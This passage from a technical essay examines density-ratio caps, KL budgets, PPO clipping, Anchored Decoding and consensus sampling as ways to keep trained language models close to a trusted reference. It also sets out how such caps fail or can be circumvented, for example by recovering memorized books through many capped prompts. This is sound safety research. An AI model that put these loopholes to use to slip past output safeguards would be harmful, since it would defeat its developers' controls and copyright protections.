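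Benefits that the score leaves out can offset rare harms in the reference's average. Suppose 99 percent of the reference's outputs each do 1 unit of good that the score misses, and the other 1 percent each do 99 units of harm. The average hidden effect is zero, but if the harmful outputs score highest, a quantilizer with f = 0.01 produces only those and does 99 units of harm each time. Carey proves that the quantilizer's guarantee weakens in this way as the possible hidden benefits grow, and disappears if they have no limit. In that case, only imitating the reference exactly has any guarantee. Among the known weaknesses, MIRI also lists references whose ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

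The same post mentions repeated decisions as another weakness. Suppose an agent makes thirty yes-or-no choices, the reference tosses a fair coin for each, and one particular sequence of answers sets off a disaster. The disaster has a probability of about one in a billion under the reference. A quantilizer that makes each choice separately with f = 0.5 can determine every answer, so it can make the disaster certain. Quantilizing whole sequences with f = 0.5 would at most double the disaster's probability. Separate quantilizing is safe if harm adds up over the decisions, since the total expected harm is then at most 1/f times the reference's, but here the harm comes only from the whole sequence.

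These problems come from the reference, or from applying f to only part of the output. They limit what a quantilizer can guarantee, but they aren't reasons to prefer a KL budget, which starts from the same reference and lets the probability of rare behaviors grow far more.

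## What do density-ratio caps give up, and can they be enforced?

A density-ratio cap limits good behavior as much as bad, because the limit depends only on an output's probability under the reference model. Suppose the reference model finds a correct proof of some theorem once in a million attempts. Under a cap of C = 1,000, training can raise that to at most once in a thousand. A KL budget of 13.8 nats would allow the trained model to find the proof every time.

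The next table compares a density-ratio cap of 1,000 with a KL budget of 6.9 nats, the natural log of 1,000. The figures are the same whether the behavior is a proof or a disk-erasing command.

| Reference probability | Highest probability, cap of 1,000 | Highest probability, KL budget of 6.9 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Certain | Certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 80% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 55% |
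| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 36.5% |

A density-ratio cap of 1,000 still lets training perfect any skill that the reference shows in at least one in a thousand outputs. It prevents reliable success on tasks the reference completes less often, which often include long ones. Suppose an agent has to get 64 steps right, and the reference gets each one right 70 percent of the time. The reference completes the task about once in 8 billion attempts. An agent that never makes a mistake is only 1.43 times as likely as the reference to get each step right, but 8 billion times as likely to finish. The cap would limit the trained agent's success rate to about one in 8 million. A KL budget would have to be at least 22.8 nats to allow perfect reliability, which would also allow any one-in-a-billion behavior to become certain.

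If a program can check the answers, developers can recover much of the loss with extra computation. A capped policy with a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the proof on each attempt has a 63 percent chance of finding it at least once in 1,000 attempts, and the checker can then pick it out. This selection can raise an output's probability by up to another factor of 1,000, which makes the combined cap a million. Only outputs that pass the check benefit, so the remaining danger is a harmful output that passes. If its reference probability is one in a billion, it can now reach one in a thousand.

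### Enforcing a cap on whole outputs

Developers can't confirm a cap by sampling, because the output with the largest density ratio may never appear in the sample. If a million outputs from the new policy all have ratios below C, a developer can be 95 percent confident that at most about three in a million outputs exceed C. An event with probability p under the reference policy then has probability at most C × p plus three in a million under the new policy. For a one-in-a-billion behavior, that bound is at least 3,000 times the reference rate. Reading the same million outputs would give a similar bound, but only for behaviors the reader recognizes, while the ratio test also covers behaviors the reader would miss.

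Even the ratio of a single rare token can be hard to measure. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the software that generates text during training with the software that computes the updates. With identical model parameters, the ratio of their probabilities varied widely for rare tokens.

A reliable cap therefore has to come from the way the system chooses outputs, as it does in best-of-n. A simple way to cap a policy that has already been trained is to draw a complete output from it and compute the density ratio, which takes one extra pass through the reference model. If the ratio is at most C, we return the output. If it is higher, we return the output with probability C/ratio, and otherwise discard it and draw a replacement from the reference. The trained policy's draws then add at most C times an output's reference probability,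 and the replacements add at most 1 times, so the overall cap is C + 1.

Drawing the replacement from the new policy instead would weaken the cap. Aloni Cohen (2026) explains in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that one of the copyright-protection algorithms by Vyas and colleagues does this. (He is not the Cohen of the teacher experiment.) The algorithm keeps drawing from the trained model until an output's ratio is within the limit. If only 1 percent of outputs meet the limit, each of those becomes 100 times as likely to be returned, so a nominal cap of 1,000 is effectively a cap of 100,000.

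Neither version suits an agent that takes actions before its full sequence is complete. The agent may already have deleted the files before anyone can compute the ratio for the whole sequence, so it needs a limit on each step.

### Small ratios at each token

Per-token limits multiply over the length of a text. If every token can be at most 1.01 times as likely as under the reference, a text of 2,083 tokens can be a billion times as likely. Keeping a 2,000-token output within a cap of 1,000 would require a per-token limit of about 1.0035. A token that the reference picks half the time could then be picked at most 50.2 percent of the time.

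A per-token cap protects less against behaviors that involve more tokens. Suppose a disk-erasing command takes ten tokens, and its probability doesn't depend on the earlier text. A per-token cap of 1.01 then lets the command become at most about 10 percent more likely at any given point. The same cap does little against a behavior that builds up through thousands of small choices, such as a slant that runs through a long report.

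### Why clipping in PPO is not a cap

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses proximal policy optimization (PPO) or a variant such as GRPO, and these methods do limit a probability ratio. For each sampled token, they divide the token's current probability by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. The usual limits on this ratio are about 0.8 and 1.2. If the output scored well, training stops pushing the token's probability up once the ratio passes 1.2. If the output scored badly, training stops pushing the probability down once the ratio falls below 0.8.

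Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write out both parts of the usual objective in *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO*. The probability ratio compares the current policy with a recent one, and only the separate KL penalty involves the fixed reference. If each batch raises a token's probability by a factor of 1.2, a one-in-a-billion token becomes near-certain after 114 batches.

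Clipping doesn't strictly enforce the limit within a batch either. It removes the incentive to push a token's ratio further, but updates for other tokens change the same network and can move that ratio well past 1.2. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* that nothing then pulls it back. Wu and colleagues accordingly list PPO and GRPO among the methods that don't enforce a trust region, a limit on how far the whole policy moves in an update.

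### Do ratio limits hold training back?

Some researchers now want to remove ratio limits on rare tokens. Qi and colleagues argue that the ratio poorly measures how much an update changes a policy. Raising a token's probability from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 gives a ratio of 100, far outside PPO's limits, but moves only about 0.1 percent of the probability. Lowering one from 99 to 80 percent moves 19 percent of the probability, but PPO allows it because the ratio is 0.81.

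They tested this by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and removing the limits for tokens with a probability below 10 percent. The model learned substantially faster. Clipping had affected mostly improbable tokens, often at points where the model was unsure how to continue.

A second comparison, which is more informative about caps, removed the two limits separately and together. Removing only the upper limit, which lets rare tokens rise faster, did not significantly speed up learning. Removing only the lower limit made early learning much faster, but performance later dropped as the model's outputs lost variety. Removing both worked best. Most of the early speedup therefore came from letting rare tokens become rarer, which a density-ratio cap never prevents. This makes the result weaker evidence against caps than the general argument suggests, though removing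 the upper limit as well did prevent the later drop in performance.

The replacement that Qi and colleagues propose limits the absolute change in a token's probability. In one approximation, the program stops pushing a token away from its old probability once the two differ by more than a threshold δ. Yao and colleagues rewrite this as a limit on the ratio:

|ratio − 1| ≤ δ / (old probability of the token)

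With δ at 0.2, a value used to illustrate the method, a token's probability can rise from one in a billion to 20 percent in one batch, a factor of 200 million. A density-ratio cap limits that factor directly, so for rare behavior the two methods are nearly opposites.

Yao and colleagues also compare their smooth penalty with an older one based on chi-squared, which divides the squared change in each token's probability by the token's old probability. Their penalty omits the division, so raising a token from one in a billion to 10 percent incurs about the same penalty as raising another from 40 to 50 percent. With the division, the first penalty is 400 million times the second. They omit it because rare tokens would otherwise dominate the penalty and make the updates unstable, but that dominance is also why chi-squared protects against rare tokens becoming likely.

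In five large experiments, the method of Qi and colleagues learned faster and more stably than the ratio-based baselines. In a smaller test, they traced collapses mainly to updates that cut a token's probability by more than 50 percentage points after a bad output, which made up at most 0.5 percent of all updates. Wu and colleagues improved stability and mathematics scores with a ratio limit that allowed somewhat larger rises than falls. Neither group counted rare harmful outputs in these experiments.

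A developer can use a cap without settling the dispute. Training can run without a cap, and the system can apply one when it generates text.

### Anchored Decoding

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, built a system that limits a strong model's divergence from a trusted one during generation, to stop the strong model from reproducing copyrighted books. The trusted "safe" model was trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, and the strong "risky" model on much broader data. Neither model needs retraining.

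At each token, the system looks for the distribution closest to the risky model's among those within a certain KL divergence of the safe model's. The answer is a weighted geometric mean:

combined(token) = safe(token)^(1 − w) × risky(token)^w / Z

Here Z makes the probabilities sum to 1, and the system searches for the largest w between 0 and 1 that stays within the budget. When the two models nearly agree, w is 1 and the system samples from the risky model without modification.

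The user sets an allowance of k nats per token, and unused allowance carries over. With k = 1, the total allowance through the twentieth token is 20 nats. If the first 19 tokens used 12 nats, 8 are left for the twentieth.

It also subtracts a "prefix debt" at the start, because some prompts are much more likely than others to trigger copying. To calculate the debt, the system takes the log ratio of the risky model's probability to the safe model's for each prompt token, then averages the five largest. The opening line of a famous novel gives a large debt, so the first few output tokens come almost entirely from the safe model. This early restriction is useful because He and colleagues found that copied passages usually start early in the output.

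They combined two safe models, TinyComma 1.8B and Comma 7B, with three risky ones, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout. TinyComma and Llama 3.1 share a tokenizer, so that pair generated text token by token, up to 200 tokens. The other five pairs generated it byte by byte, up to 800 bytes. The allowance k ranged from 0.1 to 20. The total budget K, which is k times the maximum output length, therefore ranged from 20 to 4,000 nats for the first pair and from 80 to 16,000 nats for the others.

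To measure copying, He and colleagues had the models continue excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels and scored the overlap with the real text in six ways. They looked for settings that closed at least 75 percent of the gap in copying between the risky and safe models. The table shows the best results at those settings for TinyComma and Llama 3.1. Factuality is the share of claims in generated biographies that a web search supported, and fluency is a language model's grade from 1 to 5.

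| Method | Factuality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| TokenSwap, the best competing method | 0.44 | 3.77 |
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 |

Anchored Decoding also had the best factuality and fluency among the mitigation methods for the other five pairs. For the token-level pair, it slowed generation by a factor of only about 1.1.

### What the budget guarantees

The measured drop in copying is an average over ordinary outputs. He et al. separately prove a formal guarantee that the output stays within K nats of the safe model in KL divergence. Suppose the safe model assigns a 200-token passage probability e^−600, or about a 5 percent chance per token. The next table shows how likely the passage can become under this guarantee.

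| Allowance k | Total budget K | Any policy within K nats of KL | Anchored Decoding | Any policy within K nats of max-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 3.4% | 10^−153 | 10^−252 |
| 1 | 200 | 33% | 10^−51 | 10^−174 |
| 2 | 400 | 67% | 10^−17 | 10^−87 |
| 3 | 600 | Certain | Certain | Certain |

Anchored Decoding does far better than its KL guarantee requires, because its carry-over rule limits the sum of the per-token divergences along every possible text, not only on average. To copy the passage, the system has to spread the budget over all 200 tokens. At k = 1, this raises each token's probability from 5 percent to about 55 percent at most, so copying all 200 in a row remains extremely unlikely. At k = 3, the protection is gone. In sample runs, He and colleagues likewise observed that the budget rarely had any effect at that setting.

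The carry-over rule helps much less if a single token determines whether the behavior occurs. Suppose the two models agree for 99 tokens, and the risky model then strongly favors a token to which the safe model assigns a one-in-a-billion probability. Even with k at 0.1, the system has accumulated 10 nats by then, enough to raise that token's probability to 52 percent. If the deciding token is the 200th, its probability can reach 97 percent.

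He and colleagues also derived a version that uses max-divergence. At each token, it multiplies the risky model's probabilities by a common factor and caps each at exp(budget) times the safe model's probability, choosing the factor so that the results sum to 1. In the same example, the rare token's probability could reach only one in 45,000 at the 100th position, but 49 percent at the 200th.

They tested this version on TinyComma and Llama 3.1. For the same reduction in copying, its output was more fluent than the KL version's but less factually accurate. An obscure fact often depends on a name or date to which a small model assigns very low probability. This may explain the lower accuracy, but they did not test it. Even with the KL version, accuracy on biographies of little-known people rose more slowly as k increased. It also leveled off at a lower value, because Llama itself is unreliable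 about such people.

He and colleagues keep KL as their main version, arguing that courts judge overall similarity rather than whether a single token was too probable. This is reasonable for copyright, but the argument doesn't apply to an agent that can do serious damage with one command. For any use, the guarantee is only as good as the safe model. For example, openly licensed web pages can quote protected books, so the safe model may have learned some of those passages.

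### Copying a book without exceeding the cap

A cap on each response can hold for every prompt and still fail to prevent copying. Aloni Cohen proves this by constructing a model that stays within a fixed max-divergence of a harmless one, yet whose training data a user can recover in full.

The harmless model answers every prompt with 10 random bits, so it gives any particular string with probability 1/1,024. The leaking model treats the prompt as a position in its training data and returns the 10 bits stored there with certainty. The density ratio is therefore 1,024, which is exactly a cap of 10 bits. A user who asks for each position in turn can recover a novel of 500,000 characters, at 8 bits per character, with 400,000 prompts.

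Lowering the cap slows this down but doesn't prevent it. With a cap of a tenth of a bit, the model can still give a one-bit answer that is right 53.6 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. A user who repeats the question about 5,400 times and takes the majority answer has less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting that bit wrong.

The cap holds for each answer, but the harmful event spans many answers, and their ratios multiply just as token ratios do. After n prompts, the cap on the whole conversation is 1,024^n. To limit what a user can assemble over many sessions, a developer would have to treat all those sessions as one output.

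Another of his constructions needs only one prompt. It uses the main algorithm of Vyas and colleagues, which splits the training data in half and trains a model on each half. The algorithm gives each output the smaller of its two probabilities, then rescales these smaller probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose each model has memorized its half and returns a work whenever a prompt describes the work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. If the prompt describes a book in the first half, the first model gives the book probability 1 and everything else probability 0. The second model gives the book a tiny positive probability. Only the book's smaller probability is above 0, so rescaling makes the book certain.

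This doesn't contradict Vyas and colleagues' theorem, because their limit varies with the prompt and, for this prompt, is too loose to guarantee anything.

Both models are artificial, and Aloni Cohen says that caps on single responses may still be useful in practice. He also discusses an attack on image generators by Xiang Li, Qianli Shen and Kenji Kawaguchi, who sent the same prompt repeatedly and kept the image closest to a target. When the prompt was the target's original caption, repeated attempts raised the chance of an infringing image from 0.4 percent to 13.6 percent. With optimized prompts, the chance rose from 8.5 percent to 77 percent. The protection they tested differed somewhat from the published algorithm, so Cohen treats the result as strong evidence of a weakness, but not proof.

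He proposes applying differential privacy to training itself, so that removing any one work from the data changes the probability of producing any given model by a limited factor. The limit then covers everything a user does with the model, over any number of prompts. This requires each copyrighted work to influence at most one item in the training data, which he considers hopeless for the data used to pretrain a large model. The bound also grows with the number of works. With 200,000 works and a privacy parameter of 5, the risk of copying can be about 30 million times the risk for a model trained without the work in question.

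### Abstaining when models disagree

Rescaling caused the trouble in the two-model example, and a system can avoid it by sometimes giving no answer. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes such a method for a group of models, of which at least s are safe, although nobody knows which. In each round, the method picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It then accepts the output with probability

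(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give the output) / (average of all their probabilities)

If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

This rule caps how likely any output can be. The chance of drawing an output in each round is the average of all the models' probabilities for it, which cancels the denominator in the rule. The chance of drawing and accepting it is therefore the average of the s lowest probabilities, which can't exceed the average over the s safe models. Over R rounds, no output can be more than R times as likely as under the safe models' average.

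For example, suppose three of five models are safe and erase a disk once in a billion outputs, while the other two erase one every time. With s = 3 and R = 10, the method erases a disk at most once in 100 million outputs. A KL budget could not give a comparable guarantee here, and a developer using an ordinary cap would have to know which models to trust.

The method tends to return nothing when the models disagree, and long outputs make disagreement more likely. Suppose there are two models and s is 1. If a text by one model is 0.1 nats per token less likely under the other, the gap after 500 tokens is 50 nats, and the method accepts the text with probability about 10^−21. It also rejects most outputs that only one model is likely to produce. If one model finds a correct proof in a tenth of its attempts and the other once in a million, the method returns the proof at most R times in a million.

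A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), reduces abstentions by keeping the rejected outputs. When the rounds run out, the method tosses a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of them. The cap of R no longer applies to those outputs. Suppose one of five models always gives a harmful answer that the others almost never give, and the method runs for a single round. It draws the harmful answer a fifth of the time, almost always rejects it, and then returns it after half of those rejections. The user therefore gets the harmful answer about 10 percent of the time.
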